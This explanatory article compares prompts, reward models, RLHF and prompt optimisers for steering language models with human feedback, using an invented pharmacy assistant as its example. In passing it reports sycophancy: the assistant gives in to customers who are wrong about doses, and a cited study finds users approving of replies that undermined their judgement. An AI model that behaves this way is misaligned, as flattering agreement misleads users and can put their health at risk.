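# Prompts, reward models and reinforcement learning from human feedback: comparing ways to steer a language model

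## Human feedback and where it can be applied

Human feedback is a person's judgement of something a language model has written. It may be a corrected sentence, a written complaint, a score, a choice between two answers, or just someone asking the same question again. The people who build and run models collect this feedback to improve later answers. They can add it to the text the model reads before answering, use it to train a second model that scores answers, or use it to adjust the first model's weights. The choice affects how much the work costs, how much feedback it needs, how it can fail, and whether anyone can later find out what effect the feedback had.

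Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind described the basic method for learning from human judgements in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and picked the better one. A model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward. Prompts became prominent in 2020, when Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that GPT-3 could take up a new task from a handful of worked examples placed before the question, without further training. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT, made by applying the 2017 method to GPT-3. Human judges preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3,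 which had 175 billion.

### What a language model computes

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and 100 tokens make roughly 75 English words. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model answers.

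A language model's answers depend on the prompt, which is all the text the model reads before it answers. A prompt usually opens with a system prompt, written by the operator (the company that deploys the model), followed by the conversation so far. A customer who types "no, I meant the children's dose" adds feedback to the prompt, where it stays until the conversation ends.

A model with given weights amounts to a rule that gives each possible answer a probability, and the technical name for such a rule is a policy. Write x for the prompt, θ for the weights and y for an answer made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. Then

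π_θ(y | x) = π_θ(y₁ | x) · π_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) · π_θ(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

People can get different answers from this rule by changing x or θ. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the last token, and a person or a program can score it. Because tokens are drawn at random, the same prompt can produce different rollouts. A reviewer therefore cannot tell from one bad answer whether the policy usually answers that way or the draw was unlucky.

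### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a pharmacy chain runs an assistant on its website. The assistant answers 100,000 questions a month at about 400 tokens per question and answer, for a total of 40 million tokens. The chain's reviewers have left 600 comments on its answers, with three recurring complaints: the assistant does not ask about allergies, its tone is cold, and it gives in to customers who are wrong about doses.

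Anyone can state the allergy rule in a sentence and check whether an answer follows it. Coldness is a matter of taste, so two reviewers may disagree in good faith. Giving in is a disposition that is hard to put into words. The assistant should yield when the customer is right and hold firm when the customer is wrong, but an instruction to do so doesn't teach it to tell the two cases apart.

### The prompt, the reward model and the weights

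Feedback can be written into the prompt as text. For example, the chain can add "Ask about allergies before you recommend a medicine" to the system prompt. This changes the prompt x but not the model's parameters θ, and the model generates its next answer from different probabilities.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives some idea of how much a user's comment in the prompt helps a model revise an answer. Models revised answers with and without seeing the comment. On 1,000 cases from real chats, the share of revisions that addressed the complaint rose with the comment from 70% to 89% for a larger model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. However, a third model scored the revisions by whether they addressed the comment, which favours a model that has read it. Its scores on the real chats also matched human checks poorly.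 The researchers therefore also planted errors in good answers, so that they knew the right fix. On these cases the automatic scoring matched human checks well, and the scores still rose with the comment, from 86.3% to 95.6% for the larger model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the small one.

Developers can apply human feedback to a model's weights, θ, through training, which adjusts them in many small steps to make the answers people want more probable. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to imitate good answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they train it on pairs of answers labelled to show which is better. The change applies to every later prompt without adding any text for the model to read.

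A reward model is a separate model that takes a question and an answer and returns a number, r(x, y), in place of a human judge's opinion. If the pharmacy trained a reward model and did nothing else, its customers would get the same answers as before, because neither x nor θ would have changed. The operator can use the scores by generating n answers to each question and returning the one with the highest score (best-of-n). This changes which of the policy's answers the customer sees, but not the policy itself. Developers can also use the scores to train the policy to produce answers that score well. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which in its classic form includes a reward model.

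Human feedback can go into the prompt, into the weights directly through imitation or DPO, or into a reward model, which then either selects answers or trains the weights. These are therefore not three parallel options, and it makes no sense to choose between a reward model and RLHF, because RLHF uses a reward model to train the weights.

### Forms of feedback

What a maker can do with a judgement depends a good deal on its form.

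| Form | At the pharmacy | What it tells the maker | What can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | A reviewer rewrites the answer so that it first asks about allergies | One answer that a person accepts | The prompt, as an example; the weights, as a text to imitate |
| Comment | "It never asked about allergies" | What went wrong, sometimes how to fix it | The prompt, almost as it stands; training, usually after conversion into a score, a pair or a new answer |
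| Rating | A thumbs-down, or 2 out of 5 | How good one answer seemed to one person | A reward model; the weights, through methods built for single labels |
| Preference pair | A reviewer picks the warmer of two replies | Which of the two is better | A reward model; the weights, through DPO |
| Silent signal | A customer asks the same thing again, or leaves | That something may have gone wrong | The same methods as a rating, after a program has interpreted it |

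The forms of feedback differ first in how much information they can carry. A thumbs-up/thumbs-down button carries at most one bit per press on average, and only if people choose both options equally often. If a share p of the presses are thumbs-up, the average is −p·log₂p − (1−p)·log₂(1−p) bits, or 0.47 bits when p = 0.9. If people gave a thousand thumbs-down to answers about painkillers because of a problem involving allergies, the ratings alone would not identify that problem. Someone, or some training procedure, would have to work out the cause by comparing the disliked answers with the liked ones.

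A user's comment can name what was wrong with an answer, but it can also be hard to use. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sort what users type after an unsatisfactory answer into four kinds: they rephrase the request, point out an error, point out an error and supply the correction, or ask for something that was missing. Only a supplied correction shows how to fix the answer. Many comments also concern one person. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan, a preference that shouldn't change the recipe other users get. They used a model as a filter, and it classified 47.9% of the comments in real chats as ones that should apply to all users with the same question, and the rest as relevant only to the user's own conversation. A human checker agreed with 86.1% of a sample of 165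 of these classifications.

It is not yet settled whether training can exploit the richness of written comments. Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, argue that text is a more expressive signal than a comparison. They trained a model to write summaries with a verdict placed in its prompt, then asked it for summaries under the best verdict. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model matched a standard reinforcement learning method after about 19,000 training prompts instead of 116,000. But each verdict was one of five words, from "Excellent" to "Horrible", based on a reward model's score, so it was equivalent to a five-point rating and carried at most 2.3 bits. When another language model supplied free-form comments instead, the trained model did no better than the one they had started from.

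Ratings are easy to give but hard to compare, because one person's 4 may be another's 3. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), two trained annotators scored each answer using detailed written criteria. They gave the same score 52.2% of the time and differed by more than two points 17.1% of the time. They agreed most often on the worst answers and least often on the best, so ratings may be better for catching failures than for ranking good answers.

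Preference pairs avoid the problem of the private scale, which is one reason they became the standard training data for RLHF. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert adds that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Some interfaces let the judge mark how strong the preference is, for instance on an eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce this to "A beats B" before training. Lambert also warns that the winner of a pair is only better than the alternative shown, so the winning reply to a question about a dose may still be wrong. Pairs seem to work best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, so they may become less useful as the model changes, although Lambert concedes that the evidence for this is thinly documented.

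Implicit signals, such as the length of a reply, take no extra effort from the user but require the most guesswork to interpret. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), researchers improved a chatbot by favouring the kind of message that had drawn long replies from people. Human judges preferred the result to the baseline by 12 points, but the chatbot went off topic slightly more often. Long replies are evidence of engagement, but a pharmacy customer may also write at length because the answer made no sense.

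### How often judges agree

If two competent people disagree about which answer is better, what a method learns from one of them depends partly on which person was asked. Researchers report agreement as a raw percentage or as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance: κ = (p − e)/(1 − e), where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance. If two judges agree on 70% of yes-or-no questions and each answers yes half the time, e is 0.5 and kappa is 0.4.

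People agree almost perfectly on narrow questions. Annotators in *PairPref* (2026) judged whether a user's stated preference applied to a given situation, and they agreed on 99.25% of 400 judgements, with a kappa of 0.985. The same study shows why both raw agreement and kappa should be checked. On another question, one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199, yet kappa was zero because there was no item that both rejected.

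Verdicts on which answer is better often differ. When people repeated the pairwise judgements behind *Aya Model* (2024), the second verdict matched the first 67.4% of the time (kappa 0.38). *HREF* (2024) found agreement between 59.5% and 74.3%, depending on the kind of task, and *TaP* (2025) found nearly 80%. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined MultiPref, a set of 10,000 pairs, and found that judges' preferences diverged on about 39%. Unanimity gets rarer with more judges or more options. In *SocialArena* (2026), three judges choosing among four options all agreed on 39% of items, compared with the 6% expected from random guessing. The five judges in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) were unanimous on about a quarter of items.

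An agreement rate like 67% means different things depending on whether the question has a right answer. If it does, and judges err independently, each being right with probability q, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong. The agreement rate is then q² + (1 − q)², and 67.4% puts q at about 0.8, so about one label in five is wrong. A majority of three such judges would be right about 89% of the time, so extra labels are worth buying. If the judges simply want different things, as they may over the pharmacy's tone, extra labels only give a more exact measure of which preference is more common, and training on the majority gives everyone responses that suit that preference. The allergy complaint is closer to the narrow questions in *PairPref*. The dose complaint has right answers, but judges need a pharmacist's knowledge to identify them.

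Much of the research on feedback replaces human judges with a strong language model, which is cheaper and more consistent. In *TaP*, models agreed with one another on over 90% of pairs, more than people did. Consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, since similar models can make the same mistakes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared revisions made with and without the user's comment, in cases where their automatic check found that only the revision made with the comment had fixed the problem. A strong model judged the fixed revision better in 34% of the real cases for the larger reviser and 54% for the small one. Errors in the check that sorted the cases may explain part of this result. On planted errors, where the sorting was more reliable, the figures were 54.6% and 80.9%. They also found that a model judged less accurately on questions where it had needed the comment to repair its own answer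 (72.2% against 87.7%). This makes it hard to compare feedback methods using a model's scores, because human comments are most useful where the model cannot detect the fault unaided.

### Who gives feedback

Few people click the feedback buttons on a model's answers. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) followed 372 developers at Google who used an internal coding assistant. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. Their next message showed a positive or negative mood more often, on about 8% of turns (about 7% negative and 1% positive). A model classified the mood, and its labels matched human labels on 75% of the turns checked by hand.

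Estimates of how often users give feedback in their ordinary messages vary widely. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 38,992 conversations containing feedback out of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, just under 4%. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 conversations from a similar source by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages and in 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onwards. Differences in definition and selection probably explain most of the gap. Liu and colleagues count a rephrased request or a call for more detail as feedback, and all their conversations had at least two user messages. Automatic detection also misses much of the feedback. The model they tested found only 36% of what people had marked.

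Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular users to learn why feedback comments are often as brief as "wrong". People could not always tell whether an answer was correct, did not know what the assistant had understood, struggled to phrase the problem, or gave too little detail to act on. When 20 participants used an interface with prompts and aids for these difficulties, they gave better feedback more often, so some of the noise in feedback comes from the interface.

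The people who respond are not a random sample, partly because dissatisfied users are more likely to leave. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023) gives an example in which 60% of users are satisfied and the dissatisfied are 30 percentage points less likely to return. A survey of active users would then show 68% satisfaction. If every satisfied user returns, 60 satisfied and 28 dissatisfied users remain out of every 100, and 60 out of 88 is 68%. Users are also less likely to give feedback that takes more effort. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, of whom 400 had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons and 152 had also written a comment. The survey sought out people who had given feedback, so it cannot show how common feedback is, but even in this group most had not written a comment.

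Praise is also biased. Liu and colleagues found that it was rare and that some of it came from users who were pleased that the model had gone along with an improper request. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that users gave above-average approval to conversations in which Claude, Anthropic's assistant, risked undermining their own judgement. The pharmacy should expect something similar, since a customer who is wrong about a dose and hears "you're right" has no reason to press thumbs-down. It therefore depends on its reviewers to catch such replies.

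### Four tests for comparing methods

To steer a model, the operator spends money, computing and staff time. Some of this is spent once (F) and some on every answer (c), so the total over N answers is F + N·c. For a 100-token instruction in the pharmacy's system prompt, F is close to zero, but the model must read 10 million more tokens a month. For training, F is large, but c may be zero.

The data needed is the number and kind of judgements a method requires before it works. One comment can be enough to write the allergy rule into the prompt, while a reward model has to infer the same rule from many pairs. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 for such pairs as small.

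Robustness concerns two dangers, over-optimisation and interference by outsiders. Every score is a stand-in for a judgement, and past some point, further selection or training can raise the score while making the answers worse by that judgement. Outsiders may submit false feedback to change the model's behaviour (feedback poisoning) or insert their own text into the prompt.

A change is auditable if a person can see it, find out why it was made, and undo it. With a system prompt, an auditor can compare two versions, trace a new sentence to the comment that prompted it, and delete the sentence. A computer can also list the exact differences between two sets of weights, but the list contains billions of small numbers, with no labels to show which ones affect the model's answers about allergies. Restoring the old weights undoes everything the training did, including changes the pharmacy wanted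 to keep.

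## Writing feedback into the prompt

The most direct way to use a written comment is to turn it into a line of the system prompt. A person can write the line, or a program can try many wordings and keep the one that scores best.

### Revising a prompt by hand

The work starts with sorting the comments by cause. "It never mentioned penicillin" and "this could have hurt my mother" share hardly any words, but both may come from the missing question about allergies. Suppose 200 of the pharmacy's 600 comments belong to that group. The reviewers put aside the customer questions behind 50 of them for testing and work from the other 150. The line of the system prompt that governs recommendations reads:

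> Answer questions about medicines and recommend a suitable product.

The reviewers change it to:

> Answer questions about medicines. Before you recommend a product, ask whether the customer has any allergies.

They then run both versions several times on the 50 held-out questions and on 50 ordinary questions that drew no complaint. Suppose the share of held-out questions on which the assistant asks about allergies first rises from 30% to 90%. The ordinary questions bring out a new fault, since the assistant now also asks customers who listed their allergies in their first message. The reviewers revise the line again:

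> Answer questions about medicines. Before you recommend a product, ask whether the customer has any allergies, unless the customer has already told you.

They have already seen the results on the test questions, so they try this version on new ones. If it passes, they release it, keep the old version, and check whether the complaint becomes less common.

Fifty questions are plenty to detect a rise from 30% to 90%, but too few to detect one from 50% to 55%, because with one answer per question the difference between two scores near 50% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

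Warmth is harder to state as a rule, but the reviewers can put one or two rewritten replies into the prompt as worked examples. Examples can be competitive with automatic optimisers. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) tested GPT-4o on nine tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. Its average accuracy was 71.3% without examples, 82.9% with three worked examples, and between 85.0% and 87.5% with four automatic optimisers. On one task, resolving ambiguous references, the three examples beat all four optimisers. For the dose complaint, adding a dosage table may work better.

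People who revise prompts by hand often keep poor records of their changes. *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (2026) lists this as a weakness and recommends revising by hand only for small exploratory tasks. Singhal and colleagues cite a study in which practitioners failed to document 78% of their prompt changes. The pharmacy could avoid most of the problem by storing each line of the prompt with the comments that led to it and the test scores before and after.

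### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

Prompt optimisation automates the drafting and testing. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe an optimiser whose name is short for Genetic-Pareto, and much of the later work uses it as a point of comparison. The user supplies a starting prompt, a set of example questions, a scoring function and a budget of rollouts. The scoring function returns a number and, where possible, a written explanation of it. GEPA splits the questions into a feedback set, which it learns from, and a selection set, which it uses to compare prompts. It then works in a loop:

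1. It picks one prompt from its pool as the parent. At the start the pool holds only the original.
2. It runs the parent on a small batch from the feedback set and collects the answers, any visible reasoning, the scores and the written feedback.
3. It gives all of this to a language model, which diagnoses what in the prompt led to the failures and successes and writes a revised prompt.
4. It runs the revised prompt on the same batch. If the average score has not gone up, it discards the revision. If it has, the revision joins the pool and GEPA scores it on the whole selection set.
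5. When the budget runs out, it returns the prompt with the highest average on the selection set.

The rewrites can be extensive. For a system that answers questions from several documents, GEPA started with one sentence asking for a search query and ended with a page of advice on what a second search should look for. For example, if the first document gave the population of a parish but the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

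Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people's written explanations could serve as the feedback in step 2, though their experiments used automatic scoring. The pharmacy's comments could be used there. Step 4 is harder because it requires scores for answers that did not exist when the reviewers wrote their comments. A program or a second model can check whether a new answer asks about allergies. To score tone, the pharmacy would need reviewers on call or a model that imitates their judgment.

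Small batches also lead to narrow revisions. Chen, Wang and Chen (2026) used batches of three in *AdaGEPA* and point out that a revision that fixes those three answers may weaken others that were already right. The selection set should reveal this, but only if it contains the kinds of questions whose answers got worse.

### Why GEPA keeps several prompts

An optimiser that always rewrites its best prompt can use up its budget on failed attempts if that prompt is hard to improve. To avoid this, GEPA finds the highest score that any prompt has reached on each question in the selection set. It keeps the prompts that reached at least one of these scores as possible parents, and drops any that another prompt makes redundant. It then picks a parent at random, with each prompt's probability proportional to the number of questions on which it has the highest score.

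In an invented case, the pharmacy has three prompts and three test questions:

| Prompt | Painkiller | Hay fever tablet | Customer wrong about dose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with the allergy rule | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| B, with the dosage table | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| C, with a friendlier tone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

A leads on two questions and B on one, so GEPA picks A two times in three and B one time in three. It never picks C, although C has the same average as B. An optimiser that chose prompts only by their average would keep rewriting A and might never produce one that handles doses. B needs only the allergy rule added, and a prompt that combined the strengths of A and B would average 0.87.

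Agrawal and colleagues tested this choice on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, and changed only how they picked parent prompts. GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points over the starting prompt. Always rewriting the best prompt raised it by 6.1 points, and keeping the four prompts with the highest averages raised it by 5.1. The benefit of GEPA's rule seems to come from keeping prompts that are good at different things, since keeping several prompts with high averages did no better than rewriting the single best one.

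### GEPA against MIPROv2

MIPROv2, an earlier optimiser, proposes instructions and worked examples and uses a statistical model of past scores to decide which combination to try next. GEPA beat it by about 7 percentage points on average across the six tasks in the GEPA paper. The abstract of the paper's 2026 conference version gives the margin as more than 10 points, which is true only of some single tasks. On 30 contest mathematics problems, for instance, Qwen3 8B scored 27% before optimisation, 32% with GEPA's prompt and 20% with MIPROv2's. In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) ran both optimisers again on the smaller model and found a margin of about 5 points.

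| Average over six tasks | Starting prompt | MIPROv2 | GEPA | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Agrawal and colleagues | 53.0 | 58.7 | 65.2 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, Agrawal and colleagues | 45.2 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, Chen | 51.1 | 57.6 | 62.5 | 4.9 |

The ranking can also reverse when the limit on response length changes. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) ran GEPA and MIPROv2 with Claude Haiku 4.5 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on several documents. They restricted both optimisers to rewriting instructions, without worked examples, and gave them smaller budgets than usual. With responses limited to 200 tokens, GEPA's prompts got 53.6% right and MIPROv2's 40.6%. When Han and Kim raised the limit to 1,024 tokens and changed nothing else, MIPROv2 scored slightly higher than GEPA, 63.9% to 62.2%. MIPROv2's prompts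 had led the model to reason at length before answering, and at the lower limit 47% of the responses to them ended before giving an answer.

Chen mainly wanted to know how much of the gain comes from diagnosing failures. He built a control in which a model is given a few randomly chosen examples and writes a new prompt, and a program keeps the prompt if it scores better than the best so far. The model is given no failed answers or comments. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the control matched GEPA's average over the six tasks, using 1,761 rollouts instead of 3,936. GEPA was ahead by 6 points on HotpotQA, and the control made up the difference on tasks such as instruction following and protecting private information. The tie comes from a single run, so it is only suggestive. If it holds up, much of GEPA's gain on tasks with clear rules comes from writing many prompts and testing them, and a good automatic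 check may be more useful to the pharmacy than a large stock of written comments.

### PrefPO and pairwise preferences

Qualities like tone are hard to score, so Singhal and colleagues' optimiser, PrefPO, uses comparisons instead. It starts with a pool of two prompts. In each round, it draws two prompts from the pool, runs both on the same questions, and gives both sets of answers to a judge model with a plain description of what counts as good. The judge does not see the prompts, so describing good behaviour in a prompt helps only if it improves the answers. The judge picks the better set and explains what was wrong with the other. Another model call then rewrites the losing prompt to address those criticisms, and the new version joins the pool. After 15 rounds, PrefPO selects the prompt that does best on a validation set or, if there is none, on a stated test of success.

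Rewriting the losing prompt makes sense because the judge's criticisms apply mostly to its answers, and the revised prompt can outperform every other prompt in the pool. On the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, PrefPO averaged 87.5%, MIPROv2 87.3% and GEPA 87.0%, effectively a tie.

In those runs, the judge had the correct answers. Without those answers, PrefPO's average fell to 83.9%. Its score on resolving ambiguous references fell from 81.8% to 67.7%, and extra training examples did not help, probably because the judge could not tell which answers were right. This agrees with the earlier finding by Don-Yehiya and colleagues that models judge poorly when they cannot find the fault unaided.

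GPT-5 supplied all of the preferences, so the results are not evidence about learning from people. A pharmacist could do the judging instead, and 15 comparisons is not many, although each may cover dozens of answers. The pharmacy could not simply reuse preference pairs it had already collected, because those compare old answers and PrefPO needs a judgment on the answers each new prompt produces.

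### When the search has nothing to find

An optimiser learns only if better prompts visibly score better. Suppose it tries N prompts on one question, draws M answers under each, and marks every answer right or wrong. Prompt n leads to a right answer with probability pₙ, but its measured score varies around pₙ by chance. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, show that the expected variance of the measured scores is

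(N − 1)/N² · Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + (1/N) · Σ (pₙ − p̄)²

where p̄ is the average of the pₙ. The term before the plus sign is noise. It comes from differences between answers to the same prompt and shrinks as M grows. The term after the plus sign comes from real differences between prompts, and only that part can guide the search.

If an optimiser compares two prompts using ten answers under each, and the allergy rule raises the chance of a good answer from 0.3 to 0.9, the noise is ¼ · (0.021 + 0.009) = 0.0075. The real difference contributes (0.3² + 0.3²)/2 = 0.09, which is 12 times as much, so the better prompt will almost always score higher. If a subtle rewording raises the chance from 0.50 to 0.54, the noise is about 0.0125 and the real difference contributes 0.0004, so the noise is 31 times as large. The worse prompt would then score higher about one time in three. The optimiser would need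 around 310 answers under each prompt just to make the two terms equal.

Adding questions reduces the noise, but it can also erase the signal, which is the variance between prompts. Suppose one prompt makes the assistant hold firm, so that it handles 90% of cases well when the customer is wrong about the dose and 30% when the customer is right. Another prompt makes it give way, so that it handles 30% well when the customer is wrong and 90% when the customer is right. The variance between the prompts is 0.09 on either kind of question alone, but zero on an even mix, because both prompts average 60%.

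Gao and colleagues observed this contrast with GEPA. It raised a small Qwen3 model's score from 35.0% to 39.1% on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, where a good prompt tends to help on most questions. On contest mathematics, where different problems favour different prompts, the score barely changed, from 47.0% to 46.9%. Their own method, p1, keeps only the few questions on which prompts' results differ most, then uses reinforcement learning to train a model that writes system prompts, while the answering model's weights stay fixed. Training on two of 30 problems raised the mathematics score to 54.0%.

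That was the best of several choices, however. Another pair gave 50.1%, and one problem used alone gave 45.0%, below the starting point. On IFBench, p1 did worse than training on all the questions. The filter could also mislead the pharmacy if it happened to keep only customers who were wrong about their dose, because the search would then favour a prompt that never gives way to a customer.

Even a visible gain may be luck, because the more prompts an optimiser tries on the same questions, the better the luckiest will look. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) estimate the false gain at roughly (σ/√n) · √(2 ln k), where k is the number of prompts, n is the number of questions, and σ is the standard deviation, across questions, of the difference in score between a new prompt and the old one. For one GEPA run on HotpotQA,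 with 9 prompts, 100 questions and σ = 0.181, the estimate is 3.8 points. The run had shown a gain of only 1.3 points, and the new prompt did no better than the old one on fresh questions. On mathematics problems, GEPA raised the accuracy of Qwen3.8-27B on fresh questions from 82.8% to 90.4%. The only safe way to tell a real gain from a lucky one is a final test on questions not used in the search.

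Some models gain little from prompt optimisation. In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) found that four kinds of optimiser produced no significant improvement on Qwen3.8-flash, a strong reasoning model. Many of their comparisons used only 20 test questions, too few to exclude a modest gain, but the scores were also nearly level on 190 hard science questions. They conclude that prompt search can fix errors of format and procedure but cannot supply missing knowledge. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), four of eight models gained significantly from at least one optimiser, and the largest gain was 7.6 points.

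An optimiser may also break requirements that its score doesn't measure. Han and Kim's starting prompt required a single structured data object and nothing else. With MIPROv2's prompts, the model put its reasoning before that object in 62% of responses, even with the higher token limit, compared with 2.7% under the original prompt. The requirement's key phrase survived in 61 of the 63 cases they checked, so a reviewer who only read the new prompt could easily have missed the change in the responses. The pharmacy should therefore test every requirement it cares about, including tone and length, with the settings its customers get.

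A team should test its prompts again whenever it changes models. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts GEPA optimised for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's scores by 9 points on average. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), however, GEPA's prompts worked best on the model they were optimised for, and hand-written prompts did better on some other models.

### How many instructions a model can follow

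Prompts tend to grow as people add lines, and optimisers can lengthen them too. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA expanded a hand-written prompt from 358 to 1,599 tokens and improved two scores by 1.5 and 2.8 points. At the pharmacy's volume, the extra length would add 124 million tokens a month to the present 40 million.

Longer lists are also harder to follow. In the IFScale benchmark, published by Jaroslawicz and colleagues in July 2025, a model must include between 10 and 500 given keywords in one text. According to the summary in *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), the strongest of the 20 models tested held steady up to a threshold and then declined more sharply. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports a limit for an older model, GPT-4o mini. Given rules for replacing words in a meaningless text, the model could handle 37 or 38 of them while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When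 every word needed replacing, the number fell to 18 or 19.

These rules are simple and independent, so the counts do not carry over directly to a real system prompt. Exceptions and conditions make the task harder. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests whether models can apply a written content policy, and the best of them, GPT-5.5, averaged only 54.2% on its main measure. Performance fell when the policies included exceptions like the pharmacy's "unless the customer has already told you." A smaller model built for applying such policies rose from 23.6% to 52.4% when it received the rules one at a time, which suggests that it understood many of the rules individually but could not combine them.

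For short lists, the number of instructions may matter less than which model is given them. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) compared lists of two and twelve instructions, each containing one conflict. The longer list shifted the choice between the conflicting instructions by 17.6 percentage points in the Qwen 3.5 models, but had no clear effect in Qwen 3 or gpt-oss.

Comments from different reviewers can also easily produce conflicting instructions. One group of comments may lead to "be warm and agree where you can" and another to "correct any mistake about doses". *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) tested models on cases where another task competed with the system prompt's task. Six models gave exactly the response the system prompt called for in 9.7% to 55.0% of cases. This measure is strict, and for most of the models examined, the largest group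 of failures came from carrying out the response, not from choosing between the tasks.

Models often resolve a conflict without mentioning it. In *Silent Arbitration* (2026), models received two incompatible descriptions of the character they were to play. They acknowledged the conflict in 72% of responses when asked whether both descriptions could be satisfied, but pointed it out in only 22% while doing an ordinary task. Before releasing a new line, the reviewers can therefore ask the model whether it clashes with the existing ones, which would catch many conflicts but not all.

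A clear rule still fails if the model lacks the facts to apply it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) studied cases where judging whether an action broke a policy required information outside the prompt. Adding the policy to the prompt cut violations in risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%. If a customer's penicillin allergy is on file at the pharmacy but not in the prompt, the assistant can only ask the customer and rely on the reply. A program that checks the file before a sale can catch the allergy even if the customer forgets to mention it.

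## Keeping feedback in the prompt across sessions

A correction typed into a chat is lost when the chat ends, so the same mistake can come back in the next session. Persistent memory is text that a program saves from earlier sessions and adds to the prompt in later ones. It can hold far more corrections than a system prompt because the program does not have to load all of them every time. If the pharmacy's 600 comments averaged 25 tokens each, loading them all with every question would add 1.5 billion tokens a month to the current 40 million. Loading only the three that seem most relevant to each question would add 7.5 million.

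### The memory cycle

A memory system has to select what to save, store it as text, retrieve what seems relevant to a new request, insert that into the prompt, and revise or delete anything that turns out to be wrong. Suppose a pharmacist at the chain uses a staff version of the assistant to draft replies to customers.

In the first session, a mother asks how much ibuprofen her six-year-old son can take for a fever. The assistant drafts a reply with the adult dose, and the pharmacist types, "No, give the children's dose." After the session, a second model reads the conversation, flags the correction as worth keeping and writes an entry: "For questions about ibuprofen for a son or daughter, give the children's dose." A program stores the entry with the question that led to it, the pharmacist's name and the date.

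In the second session, a father asks about ibuprofen for his four-year-old daughter, who has earache. The program turns his question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of the stored questions. The closest match is the mother's question, with a similarity of 0.91. That is above the threshold of 0.80, so the program inserts the entry for her question into the prompt, and the first draft has the right dose.

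In the third session, a woman asks how much ibuprofen her son, who is 34, can take for a sore back. Her question has a similarity of 0.88 to the mother's earlier question, so the program inserts the entry again, and the assistant drafts a reply with a dose too small to help him. The pharmacist catches the mistake and rewrites the entry: "If the patient is under 12, give the children's dose of ibuprofen."

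The fault arose when the second model wrote the entry without the boy's age. Raising the threshold to 0.90 would have kept the entry out of the third session, but also out of many sessions about real children whose parents phrased the question differently. Similar questions are about the same subject, but the same correction may not apply to both.

A system can also save an instruction too early. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Promptile*, collected 1,445 work prompts from nine experienced ChatGPT users and interviewed them about which instructions deserved reuse. The users wanted to keep an instruction only if it had repeatedly produced good results, and one would not save a poorly performing prompt even if it said exactly what they wanted. Some instructions, such as a request to make "this" simple enough for a primary school pupil, also made no sense without the preceding answer.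 Before saving an instruction, their system therefore looks for evidence that it worked. After retrieving an instruction, the system checks it against the new task's scope and explicit wording, and lets the user edit what goes into the prompt.

### MemPrompt

The cycle goes back to *MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022), a system built around GPT-3. It started from the problem that people often cannot correct an answer because they don't already know it. But they can usually tell whether the model understood what they wanted, so MemPrompt has the model state its understanding of the request along with its answer, and the user corrects the understanding.

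In one example, a user asks which word is similar to "good", and GPT-3 replies that the homophone of "good" is "wood". The user explains that "similar to" means "with a similar meaning", and the program stores the question with this explanation. When someone later asks for a word similar to "surprised", the program finds the earlier question and adds its explanation to the new question. GPT-3 then answers with the synonym "amazed".

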